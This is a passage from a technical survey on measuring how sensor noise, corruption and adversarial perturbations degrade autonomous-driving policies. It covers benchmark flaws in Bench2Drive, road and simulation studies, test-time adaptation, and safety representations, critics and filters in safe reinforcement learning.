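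Under either definition, a stopped car accumulates no cost unless something hits it. A policy that freezes whenever its readings look odd could therefore have a perfect safety record under noise and be useless as a driver. Measuring reward or route completion reveals this failure. But reward alone can hide a loss of safety. In the MetaDrive test of Fan and colleagues, deliberately chosen errors raised the mean cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while the mean reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

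Total cost can also fall because driving got worse. An episode's total cost is the violation rate per step multiplied by the number of steps, and a crash ends the episode early. Fan and colleagues saw this with a simulated drone that had to stay inside a boundary. As they raised the perturbation size from 0.01 to 0.20, violations per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At the larger sizes, the total cost per episode fell. The average total was about 27 at the smallest size, while an episode with 0.264 violations per step that ended after 100 steps would total only about 26.

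The violation rate per step corrects for this, but a stopped car still lowers its rate with every stationary step. A noise test therefore needs the rate, the share of episodes that end early, and some measure of progress. For a physical robot, Fan and colleagues included early exits in a single figure by counting every step the robot failed to drive after leaving the track as a violation. If a robot commits 10 violations and leaves the track after 93 of 300 steps, the figure is (10 + 207)/300, or 72%.

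### Sweeps, corruption suites and worst-case searches

In a noise sweep, researchers repeat a test at increasing noise levels and plot the results. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren et al., 2021) reports an early sweep on a real car. The driving policy, trained by reinforcement learning, took a short list of numbers as input, such as the car's distance from its path and the positions of nearby vehicles. The car drove at a real intersection, but a simulator supplied all the other traffic. The researchers added Gaussian noise at seven levels, from none to a standard deviation of 0.30 metres on the other vehicles' positions, 0.30 m/s on their speeds and 8.4 degrees on their headings. The noise on the car's own distance from its path reached only about 10 centimetres.

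At each level, the car made one left turn. Guan and colleagues then compared the spread of steering angle, acceleration, sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast the car rotates). The spread hardly changed up to level 3 and grew above that, mainly because the steering became more erratic. They concluded that the method was robust because the values stayed within a reasonable range.

This evidence is weak by present standards. One turn per noise level cannot show how often a rare failure occurs, and the noise results include neither a collision count nor a driving score. The spread of the steering angle is closer to a measure of policy sensitivity than of driving performance, since a car can steer smoothly and still hit another vehicle. The system also included a "safety shield", software that replaces an action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe, so the experiment did not test the policy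 alone.

Later work has moved toward full routes, structured faults and scores that count violations. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) replays each CARLA route with the camera corrupted, with the lidar corrupted, and with both corrupted. The corruption lasts for the whole route, which is more realistic than corrupting each frame independently, as simpler tests do. Some severities lie outside the range used in training. The paper reports driving scores averaged over three runs of the full route set.

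A corruption suite uses several types of fault, each at several severities, instead of a single noise level. Liao and colleagues applied six sensor corruptions, including fog, snow and motion blur, to recorded driving scenes at three severities, with 5,689 frames for each type. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a driving dataset, has 12 corruption types and five severities. Unlike a sweep over Gaussian noise, a suite can show that a policy handles darkness but not snow.

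The severity steps have no common unit, however. Fog at step 3 is not necessarily as severe as blur at step 3, so an average over the grid depends on which faults the designers included and how strong they made each step. Most such suites are also open-loop, and good results on recorded data may not carry over to the road.

A worst-case search looks for the most harmful error within a perturbation set. At each time step, an algorithm starts from the true observation, uses some model of the policy to calculate which small change would do the most damage, makes that change, and repeats. Fan and colleagues made 25 changes per time step and clipped the result so that no number in the observation differed from its true value by more than ε.

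The average error under random noise is a poor guide to what such a search will find. In the earlier example of steering computed from 120 equally weighted readings, the worst error occurs only when the noise on every reading has a particular sign. If the noise on each reading has a fixed size and a random sign, the chance of that pattern is one in 2¹²⁰, about one in 10³⁶. No feasible number of random trials would include it, so the average error over those trials would look reassuringly small.

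Random changes and changes chosen by a search also differ in their effect on hardware. Fan and colleagues tested a small robot car on an indoor track, changing each number in its encoded camera image and motion readings by at most 0.1. The car never left the track in five runs with random changes, but it left the track in 17 of 19 runs with changes chosen by their search.

A search shows only that an error at least as harmful as the one it found exists, so a policy that survives may have faced a weak search. A different search on the same robot, at the same ε, caused exits in 3 of 10 runs. A tester who had used only that search would have thought the policy much safer than it was. Random noise is also a useful control, because in 3 of the 15 simulated conditions the search by Fan and colleagues did no better than the strongest baseline with the same access to the policy.

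The relevance of the worst case depends on the threat. In ordinary weather, a search for the most harmful pattern of errors may greatly overestimate the loss of performance, because the errors that rain causes aren't chosen to do the most harm. Random noise may underestimate the loss if real faults are correlated, and a corruption suite is probably the better guide in that case.

### Three quantities called robustness

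Suppose policy A scores 90 with clean observations and 60 under noise, while policy B scores 70 and 58.

| | Clean score | Score under noise | Drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Policy B | 70 | 58 | 12 | 83% |

Papers use "robustness" for any of the last three columns. B loses less and retains more, so it is more robust by either measure, but A still drives better with or without the noise. A is therefore the better choice for a car that will encounter this noise, while B is more useful for studying which training method reduces the harm from noise.

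Testing at a single noise level is also not enough to compare the policies. If both keep losing points in proportion to the noise, B overtakes A once the noise is about 11% stronger. Testing at a range of noise levels would show this change in ranking.

The share of a score that a policy retains under noise is only meaningful if the score has a meaningful zero. Driving score does, but reward often doesn't. Adding a constant bonus of 100 to every episode's reward would raise A's share from 67% to 84% without changing how it drives. Ratios of cost are worse, because a well-trained policy's cost without noise is close to zero. In the MetaDrive test, cost rose from 0.01 to 11.93, a factor of about 1,200. That factor is large mostly because the initial cost was so small. The absolute increase in cost is easier to interpret.

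Other studies compare a model with the same type of model without the proposed component. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, for example, defines robustness as performance preserved relative to that baseline. This isolates the component's effect but doesn't measure how much performance either model lost.

### Problems in Bench2Drive's protocol

All these comparisons are valid only if the test scores the policy's own driving. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive, by then the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, does not always do this.

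The first problem is that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the model's steering. The controller converts the model's waypoints to a steering angle, but it also calculates the angle toward the next target point on the route and uses that angle instead whenever it is smaller or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, this happens in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched off this override on a ten-route subset, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of VAD, another camera-based model, barely changed (52.37 to 52.49). Of the eight models they evaluated, only these two use the default controller.

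A baseline that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers toward the target point scored 48.57, within five points of both models under the default protocol. Sensor noise could not lower that score, so the baseline would rank as the most robust policy on the benchmark if robustness were measured by the share of the score kept under noise. The default controller could also hide the effect of noise on ordinary models. If a bad reading makes a model swerve, its steering angle becomes large, and the controller is then likely to use a smaller angle instead.

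The target points are also faulty. In the training data they lie about 5 metres ahead of the car, but in the test their median distance was 64.6 metres for UniAD and 16.6 metres for VAD. Even the clean condition therefore included an input unlike anything in training. With the steering fix in place, using target points more like those in training raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32.

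The corrections may change the ranking of the models. On the full 220 routes, UniAD scored 45.81 and VAD scored 42.35 in the published results that Wang and colleagues collected. With both corrections, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured 37.58 for UniAD and 46.18 for VAD.

Bench2Drive's comfort score has a more basic defect, which is that it favors cars that stand still. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts those in which acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and rotation stay within limits. Several programming errors, such as comparing degrees with limits in radians, make nearly every segment fail when the car is moving, while a stationary car always passes. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97, and the two models with the highest comfort had the lowest driving scores. A sensor fault that left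 a car stranded would therefore raise its comfort score. Fixing the errors and scoring comfort per stretch of road instead of per second reduced the correlation to 0.06. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) omits the comfort score because of measurement problems.

### Test scenarios and trained policies

Training a network involves chance, for instance in its starting weights and the order of its data, so two runs of the same method with different random seeds can produce policies that drive differently. Testing one policy on more scenarios makes its score more precise, but doesn't show how another run would have turned out.

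Suppose that scores vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that the average scores of policies trained with different seeds vary with a standard deviation of 6. If a researcher trains one policy and tests it on 1,000 scenarios, the result estimates that policy's average score with a standard error of about 1 point, but it estimates the training method's average score with a standard error of about 6.1. Testing five policies, each on a different set of 200 scenarios, requires the same amount of testing and reduces the second error to about 2.8. Testing the single policy on a million scenarios would reduce it only to about 6.

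Training takes a lot of compute, so many studies train one policy per condition. In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues used one policy per environment and 50 episodes per perturbation size. Jia and colleagues state that their original Bench2Drive comparison has no error bars over random seeds. In that comparison, VAD scored 39.42 and UniAD-Base scored 37.72, but retraining either model might have reversed their order.

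## What noise and sensor faults do to current driving models

Most tests of driving models with faulty sensor data are still open-loop, meaning the model is tested on recorded drives and doesn't control the car. Some tests run in simulation, and one large study included a public street. The results consistently show that sensor faults can make driving much worse, but they differ on which faults do the most damage, partly because an error that looks harmless on a recording can cause a moving car to hit a parked one.

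### A real car with altered sensor data

Lambertenghi and colleagues applied 41 camera perturbations and 31 lidar perturbations to two driving systems. They began with an open-loop test, altering a 128-second recording and measuring how much each system's output changed. Next, they replayed sensor data on the test car's computers to see which perturbations ran fast enough for live use. Finally, they ran a closed-loop test on a real street, in which software altered the live camera or lidar data of a Volkswagen Passat while the system under test drove it.

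The camera system is a fairly small neural network that converts each image into a steering command, trained by imitation on 150 drives. The lidar system is a conventional set of separate modules that group nearby lidar points into obstacles using a geometric rule and plan a path around them on a map, so it contains no learned driving policy. Any difference between the two systems could come from their design as well as their sensors.

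The street was 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly blocked the lane. The car always drove at 20 km/h, so the tests could reveal bad steering but not late braking. Each camera perturbation had to finish within 33 milliseconds. Simulated fog and rain both took longer, so the road test did not measure how either affects the camera system.

Results on the recordings predicted failures on the road poorly. For the camera system, the offline measure was the mean squared difference between the steering commands with and without the perturbation. Larger offline errors tended to go with more road failures (rank correlation 0.56), but none of the five settings with the largest offline errors was among the five with the highest road failure rates. For the lidar system, the offline measure was the share of obstacles it no longer detected. The correlation was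 0.40, and two of the five settings with the largest offline errors were also among the five with the highest road failure rates.

Offline error and driving on the road were badly mismatched for two of the camera perturbations. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, had an average offline error of 0.23, but on the road it made the car turn too sharply and fail at the three highest severities. Simulated raindrops had an offline error of 0.80, more than three times as large, yet the car finished its route with them at full severity.

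An average over a recording also hides brief errors. With all but one of the camera perturbations, at least one steering command was off by more than a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel. The car can probably recover from one such command on an empty, straight road, but perhaps not in a curve beside a parked van. The average counts both errors equally, but the failures on the road clustered at a few points along the route.

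The comparison of the two top-five lists is less reliable than the correlations. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested each perturbation at its highest severity first, tried lower severities only after a failure, and list one outcome for each setting. With one run, a failure rate is either 0% or 100%, so many settings tie for worst and the choice of five is partly arbitrary.

### How the camera and lidar systems failed

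About 15 of the 36 camera perturbations that ran fast enough caused a failure at some severity. With simulated snowflakes, the steering was so erratic at four of the five severities that the run could not properly begin. With sun glare, the car got about halfway before it steered too little in a turn and drifted outward. JPEG compression made the car turn too sharply at the three highest severities. Gaussian, impulse and speckle noise caused no failure even at full strength.

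The car sometimes finished the route without driving well. With histogram equalization, a contrast adjustment, it finished, but its steering command changed almost five times as much from frame to frame as it did with zigzag lines drawn over the image.

Of the 20 lidar perturbations tested on the road, 16 caused a failure at one or more of the three severity levels, and six did so at all three. Most of these failures were collisions. Impulse noise, which displaces scattered points, caused failures at every severity even though the system still detected about 96% of the obstacles in the recording. Randomly removing points from the point cloud reduced the system's offline detections by about a quarter, but the car still completed its drive.

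Lambertenghi and colleagues observed that parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections during the drives and then came back, which they suggest may have kept the planner from settling on a path. Such gaps would barely change a detection rate averaged over a whole run. In the runs without a failure, the system kept at least 94% of its detections of vehicles within 5 metres, but this figure excludes the runs that crashed, where the gaps mattered most.

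Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that camera faults tend to cause abrupt steering, while lidar faults degrade detection more gradually. This describes their two systems well but is weaker evidence about cameras and lidar in general, because the camera network steered directly and the lidar system had a planner in between. Testing a learned policy that steers directly from lidar would help show whether the difference comes from the sensor or the planner.

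### Fine-tuning on perturbed images

The same study tested a remedy for the camera network. Lambertenghi and colleagues made one altered copy of each training image, with a randomly chosen perturbation and severity, then fine-tuned the network on both the originals and the copies. They drove the original and fine-tuned networks along the full route with real disturbances: wet ground, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops. They ran each network three times per condition.

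| Condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 runs completed | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the sun in the camera, two of the original network's three runs ended in a collision within the first 14% of the route.

This evidence is unusually direct because the disturbances were physical and the car was moving, but there were few runs. A fine-tuned network with a true success rate of only 37% in one condition would complete three runs out of three about one time in 20. The four difficult conditions together give 12 successes out of 12, which makes a true rate below about 78% unlikely if the conditions are equally hard.

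Besides chance in the driving, the additional training itself might explain some of the improvement. The fine-tuned network learned from about twice as many images, and the study had no third network with the same amount of extra training on clean ones. In normal weather, the fine-tuned network stayed slightly closer to the reference path (1.02 metres away on average, compared with 1.18 for the other network), which fits this possibility. Both networks also drove the street they had trained on, though in a different season and with different parked cars.

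The original network finished its route with simulated raindrops at full severity but failed all three runs with real ones. The comparison is loose because the runs took place on different days and the real-raindrop route was longer, but it suggests that the strongest simulated raindrops were milder than real water on the glass. Training on the simulated raindrops still seems to have helped, so crude perturbations can apparently be useful in training, though predicting failures may require realistic ones.

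### Camera noise in simulated driving

Closed-loop simulation is the next closest thing to a road test. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran five driving models on ten Bench2Drive routes, with clean inputs and with Gaussian noise at severity 5. They repeated the noisy runs with a method that adjusts the model while it drives.

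| Model | Clean driving score | With noise | With noise and adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.00 | 68.63 | 74.24 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.57 | 40.56 | 45.28 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.42 | 50.01 | 59.34 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.34 | 38.74 | 43.74 |
| TCP-traj | 54.56 | 52.14 | 56.01 |

Under the same noise, TCP-traj's score fell by 2 points and SparseDriveV2's by 42. SparseDriveV2 dropped from second place to fourth, and its collision rate rose from 20% of routes to 80%. TCP-traj kept the largest share of its score, but it started with the lowest score and already collided on 60% of routes without noise. SimLingo lost 20 points but still scored highest under noise.

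The test used only ten routes, or about 1.5 kilometres of driving at Bench2Drive's usual route length of about 150 metres. A crash on one more route would raise the collision rate by 10 percentage points. Fang and colleagues state that they average their results over three random seeds, yet every success and collision rate in this test is a multiple of 10%, as a single pass over ten routes would produce. The 42-point loss is probably too large to be chance, but small differences between the models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

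### Adapting the model during the drive

Fang and colleagues' method belongs to a family called test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model using the unlabelled data it receives in use. Adaptation needs a signal of what to improve, and no one is labelling the road as the car drives. Their method minimises a sum of two terms:

L = H + λ · ‖p̂ − p‖²

The first term, H, is the average uncertainty of the model's perception outputs. If the model assigns probability q to a possible object, that output contributes −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q), which is greatest at q = 0.5 and zero at q = 0 and q = 1. In the second term, p is the car's measured position, and p̂ is the position the model would have predicted for this moment from the previous frame. The weight λ is 1 by default.

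After each frame, the method tries a small change to the parameters that scale and shift signals inside the network. It limits how far these parameters can move from their recent average, and keeps the change only if it reduces the second term. The method adjusts about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million parameters and takes 47 milliseconds per frame.

Both terms are necessary because a model can become confident but wrong. On UniAD with noisy images, the position term alone reduced path error but slightly increased collisions, while the uncertainty term alone reduced collisions but hardly changed path error. Using both recovered 30% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 35% of the increase in collisions. These figures come from open-loop tests on nuScenes recordings.

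The second term may help less in a closed loop, where the model itself drives the car. In a recording, the measured position p comes from a car driven by a human, so reducing the second term pulls the model toward the human's path, one frame late. In a closed loop, p results from the model's own plan. If noise makes the model swerve and the car carries out the swerve accurately, the predicted and measured positions agree, so the second term does not correct the swerve.

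Adaptation still raised the closed-loop scores of all five models by 4 to 9 points. TransFuser++ improved most, and its collision rate fell from 70% to 40%. But where Fang and colleagues had tried several configurations of a model, they reported the one with the best adapted score on these same routes, which biases the gains upward. TCP-traj scored higher with noise and adaptation than with clean images, so differences of a point or two clearly have causes other than the noise.

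Average "recovery", the share of the loss that adaptation restores, can also mislead when a model's loss is tiny. Across six models on nuScenes, the mean recovery of path accuracy was 36%, but it falls to about 25% without CoIRL-AD, which recovered 95% of a loss of only 0.02 metres. On the NAVSIM benchmark, which simulates a planned path without letting other traffic react, adaptation raised the scores of seven planners by between 0.2 and 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. Five of them had lost about 10 points or more to the noise.

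The method also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. Fang and colleagues combined motion blur with random errors in UniAD's position and heading. At a typical position error of 1 metre and a heading error of 2 degrees, adaptation recovered 58% of the path accuracy that had been lost. It recovered 4% at 2 metres and 5 degrees, and none at 4 metres and 10 degrees.

### A model that explains its plans

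Some newer driving models explain their plans in writing, so the effects of noise can be observed in the explanation as well as the plan. *Lost in Fog* tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action model (one that combines images, text and driving outputs). From camera images and the car's recent motion, it generates a path of 64 waypoints over 6.4 seconds and a short statement of its reasons. The open-loop test covered 1,996 recorded scenarios under eight conditions. With clean images, the path error was 2.00 metres, compared with 6.32 metres for a straight line at constant speed.

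| Condition | Rise in path error | Explanations that changed | Paths that shifted by more than 5 m in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 m | 18% | 19% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | 35% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 m | 45% | 61% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 m | 53% | 71% |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 17% | 18% |
| Dense fog | 0.09 m | 34% | 47% |
| Dark (0.4 × brightness) | 0.05 m | 39% | 52% |
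| Bright (1.6 × brightness) | 0.06 m | 32% | 35% |

The average loss is small, at most 15%. *Lost in Fog* argues that this average hides a dangerous tail, because 71% of paths shifted by more than 5 metres under the heaviest noise, enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. This seems mistaken, because the shift is defined as the norm of the difference between two whole paths, so it accumulates over all 64 waypoints. The mean shift over all conditions is about 10 metres, which is too large to be a per-waypoint average. Neither path is more than 2.3 metres from the recorded one on average, so the two cannot be more than 4.3 metres apart on average. A total shift of 5 metres corresponds to 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres, at a typical waypoint, which could still matter beside a parked car but is well short of a lane's width.

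The paths moved more than the rise in path error suggests, because a perturbed path can end up closer to the human's path or further from it, and the changes in error partly cancel in the average.

*Lost in Fog* mainly found that the path shifted more when the explanation changed. The average shift was 21.8 metres, or about 2.7 metres at a typical waypoint, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed word-for-word the same. In one case, the explanation changed from keeping distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping to the lane because nothing needed attention. The new wording was just as confident, so a passenger reading it would have had no hint that the camera was failing.

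A changed explanation could therefore act as an alarm. Under the mildest noise, it flagged 79% of the paths that shifted by more than 5 metres in total and gave a false alarm on 4% of the others. Under the heaviest noise, it flagged 63% and gave a false alarm on 27% of the others. But the alarm compares the explanation with one from a clean image of the same moment, which a car with a dirty camera doesn't have. *Lost in Fog* proposes comparing explanations across successive frames instead, but has not tested this.

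Some of the changes in the explanations may also have little to do with perception. Alpamayo R1's word choices are partly random. The experiment used the same random seed for the clean and perturbed runs, but even a slight change in the image can change one word and then everything after it. This could explain why the mildest noise changed 18% of the explanations with almost no effect on path error. Running the clean images with several seeds would show how much the wording varies without noise.

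Producing an explanation seems to improve the model's path, but it gives little extra protection against noise. Cutting the explanation off after one token raised the average error across all conditions from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. The increase was 0.30 metres both with clean images and under the heaviest noise.

The best of six simple image filters reduced the average shift of about 22 metres by only 0.7 metres, a change that was not statistically significant. *Lost in Fog* reports that filtering reduced the largest shifts and increased the smallest, and recommends filtering only when degradation is severe. But if the samples were grouped by their shift without a filter, any random change to the output would tend to produce this pattern, because extreme values usually become less extreme on a second measurement. Testing the recommendation would require measuring severity independently of the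 unfiltered shift.

Driving models that take text prompts are also exposed to errors in the text, unlike purely visual policies. Liao and colleagues tested five corruptions of the text prompt in addition to sensor corruptions, and *Lost in Fog* summarises their result as fragility to prompt attacks.

### Which faults do the most harm

The table compares the faults that several of these studies tested. For the two models tested on recordings, it gives the rise in path error relative to clean images.

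| Fault | Camera network on the road | Lidar system on the road | UniAD on recordings | Alpamayo R1 on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Passed at full severity | Failed at two of three severities | 47% | 15% at σ = 70 |
| Fog | Not tested | Failed at all three severities | 10% | 5% in dense fog |
| Snow | Passed in one version, failed in another | Failed at two of three severities | 26% | Not tested |
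| Added brightness | Passed at full severity | Not applicable | 4% | 3% |

Extra brightness did little harm in any of these tests. Gaussian noise had the largest effect on both models tested on recordings but caused no failures in the camera network on the road. Such contradictions may arise from differences in how the noise is simulated. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two camera versions of snow, called snow and snowflakes, and only snowflakes made the car fail, so the way snow is drawn can apparently matter as much as its presence.

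Fog seems to affect the camera models only mildly, which is surprising given that NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns crashes in poor visibility. This is likely because path error is averaged over many frames in which the right action is to keep going, and fog rarely changes that. Fog is dangerous in the occasional frame where it hides something. It can also affect older models more. In Fang and colleagues' fog test, ST-P3's path error rose from 3.28 to 5.77 metres.

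Faults outside the usual list of weather conditions may be worse. For UniAD, motion blur combined with a position error of only 0.2 metres and a heading error of half a degree raised path error from 0.94 to 1.62 metres, more than the strongest Gaussian noise did. The test doesn't show how much of the increase came from the blur. Losing all the cameras is worse still. In an open-loop test on nuScenes in *Bridging Past and Future* (2025), blank images raised a model's path error from 0.59 to 2.76 metres and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. With only the front camera working, path error rose slightly, to 0.68 metres, but the collision rate more than doubled, to 0.22%.

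None of these experiments included delay. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, the camera link's median delay of 27 milliseconds raised a simulated model car's path error by only about 10%, to 2.4 centimetres. According to the paper, occasional bursts of delay matter more than the median.

These results don't support an overall ranking of faults because the studies measure noise and its effects differently. Fang and colleagues describe noise by its level on a software library's scale, *Lost in Fog* by its standard deviation, and Lambertenghi and colleagues by the levels of a different library. The path errors cover up to 3 seconds in one case and 6.4 seconds in another, and the road test measured something other than path error.

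Which corruption does more harm depends on the model, even with the same severities and the same metric. In Fang and colleagues' open-loop tests, Gaussian noise raised UniAD's path error to 1.38 metres, while snow raised it to 1.18. For DiffusionDrive, snow was much worse (1.03 metres, against 0.77 with noise). The order can also depend on the metric within a single model. Snow barely changed CoIRL-AD's path error (from 0.63 to 0.64 metres) but almost tripled its collision rate (from 0.18% to 0.53%).

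## What a safety-aware representation is

A safety-aware representation is an internal input or feature trained to describe how near the vehicle is to a safety violation, such as a collision. The policy receives it as an extra input, whereas fine-tuning on perturbed images and adapting the model during the drive both change how the model handles bad sensor data.

Researchers have proposed several methods for learning safety-aware representations. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes two of them. SafeSLAC learns a compact model of the environment that also predicts cost. FCSRL trains features to be consistent with the environment's dynamics and with feasibility (roughly, whether the agent can still satisfy its constraints). SRPL is the most directly relevant to driving under noise. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy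 Learning* introduced it in February 2025 and was presented at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations.

SRPL was designed to make safe reinforcement learning less conservative, not to handle noisy sensors. A policy that receives heavy penalties early in training may stop exploring before it learns the task. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated hand had to turn a pen without dropping it. With a very strict cost limit of 0.01, the CPO algorithm learned a policy that did not move the hand at all.

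Information about danger can help an agent learn, as in a small grid world where an agent had to cross an island without stepping into water. Without this information, the agent learned to shuttle between two or three squares near the start, because its estimates of future reward had become low everywhere. When its input also included the distance to the nearest water, it learned that squares beside the water were risky and squares further away were not, and it reached the goal. A car has no exact measure of its distance from a crash, so SRPL trains a network to predict one.

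### How the steps-to-cost model learns

The steps-to-cost model is a neural network S that takes a state s and outputs a probability for each possible number of steps until the next violation:

Sₜ(s) = P(δ(s) = t | s)

where δ(s) is the number of steps that will actually pass. Training needs no human labels, because the simulator reports every violation. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's version for driving, the procedure is:

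1. The policy drives, and the software records the observation and the cost at every step.
2. Working backward from the end of the drive, the software labels each step with the number of steps to the next violation. A step with a violation gets 0.
3. It caps the labels at a maximum called the safety horizon, H. Steps with no later violation also get H.
4. It sorts the labels into bins of width b.
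5. The network learns to predict the bin from the observation.
6. The policy receives the observation joined to the predicted distribution, and an ordinary safe reinforcement learning algorithm updates it.

Suppose a drive lasts ten steps, and the car collides at step 7 but keeps going. With a horizon of 6 and a bin width of 2, there are three bins.

| Step | Steps to next collision | Capped label | Bin |
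|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 or more |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 or more |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 or more |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 or more |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2–3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2–3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0–1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 8 | None | 6 | 4 or more |
| 9 | None | 6 | 4 or more |

The last bin combines steps that came four or five steps before the collision with steps that had no collision within the horizon. Steps 8 and 9 also count as safe for the whole horizon, although the recording ends almost immediately afterwards. If the car was about to hit something else at step 11, the labels would not show it.

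The network's training loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

L = −E[ log S(y | s) ]

where y is the correct bin. If the network gives the correct bin a probability of 0.5, the loss for that example is 0.69, and at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. The average is lowest when the predictions match the real frequencies. Suppose the training data contains 100 nearly identical situations, of which 10 led to a collision within one step and 90 led to none for at least four. The best prediction is then 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for the three bins.

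For driving, Keswani and Bhattacharyya used a horizon of 60 steps and a bin width of 2 steps, which gives 30 bins and lengthens the policy's input from roughly 150 numbers to 180. At ten steps per second, the horizon is six seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 90 metres. The distance sensors have a range of only 50 metres, so predictions for the later bins have to depend more on general patterns, such as traffic density, than on any particular obstacle.

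They based these settings on tests in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, in which narrower bins worked better. Longer horizons also helped up to about 50 steps, after which performance levelled off and fell slightly. The original driving experiments used a horizon of 40 steps and a bin width of 4, which gives 10 bins.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that each prediction takes 52 milliseconds on average and consider this a minimal burden. At ten decisions per second, each prediction would use about half the available time. The network has only about 140,000 weights, so most of the delay probably comes from the surrounding software.

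The steps-to-cost model takes the same observation as input as the policy does, so it adds no information about the road. It can make the information already in the observation easier to use, but it cannot make up for lidar returns that fog has removed.

### What the labels leave out

The original paper acknowledges that SRPL has difficulty with distant dangers. Its example is a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the start of the track is already headed for that state, but it is labeled safe because the violation is many steps away. The same would happen with a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street 200 steps before it meets another vehicle. The paper argues that such cases are not typical of high-risk systems.

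The labels also don't reflect how severe the harm is. Any positive cost produces a label of 0, so brushing a parked car at walking pace gets the same label as hitting a pedestrian at full speed. The steps-to-cost model can therefore signal to the policy that a violation is near, but not how bad it would be.

Another weakness is that the labels depend partly on which policy was driving, because they record what happened next. A car approaching a wall might get a label of 3 if an early policy failed to brake, and 60 if a better policy braked in time. The paper, however, describes its representation as a property of the state, and gives the example that driving in the wrong lane is dangerous whatever the policy.

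SRPL limits this problem by training only on recent drives, discarding the oldest first. Old drives contain mistakes that the policy no longer makes, but the newest drives alone cover too few situations.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely the policy is to fail in the future, or how much cost it will incur, if it takes a particular action now. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, defined one for failures that end the episode:

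Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is the discount factor. During training on a new task, the critic removes any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and the policy chooses among the rest.

A critic outputs one number, so it can give the same value to an immediate danger and a distant one. With γ at 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in ten steps has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A 39% chance of a crash at the next step, with no danger afterwards, has the same value. The immediate danger requires hard braking, whereas the distant one leaves time for a gentler manoeuvre. For the distant crash, a steps-to-cost model with bins of width 2 would put all its probability in the bin for 10–11 steps. For the immediate danger, it would put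 39% in the bin for 0–1 steps and the rest in the last bin.

One advantage of the critic is that it compares actions. The steps-to-cost model estimates the danger of a state but not whether steering left or right would reduce it. The policy has to learn that from reward and cost.

Srinivasan and colleagues also recognised that training data can mislead a critic. If the data includes drives by a reckless early policy, a cautious action may look dangerous because of the reckless ones that followed it. They therefore trained their critic on drives by policies that the critic itself had restricted. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Before each step, the method samples up to 100 actions in search of one below the risk threshold, and takes the least risky if none qualifies.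 In simulated robot tasks, it reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. In the SRPL experiments, the same method satisfied its constraints well but performed its tasks conservatively.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes and changes any that would lead to danger. A critic becomes part of a filter when software uses it to reject actions, as in both of those studies. According to *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), the simplest filter lets the policy act freely until the vehicle reaches the edge of the set of states from which it can still stay safe, then hands control to a fallback policy.

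A smoother kind uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the boundary. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α · h(current state)

for some α between 0 and 1. Suppose h is the distance to a wall in metres and α is 0.1. A car 10 metres away may then approach by at most 1 metre in the next step, and a car 2 metres away by at most 20 centimetres. Oh and colleagues tested a learned filter of this kind with 83 people in a racing simulator. It improved safety compared with driving unaided, and participants found it more comfortable than a filter that intervened only at the last moment.

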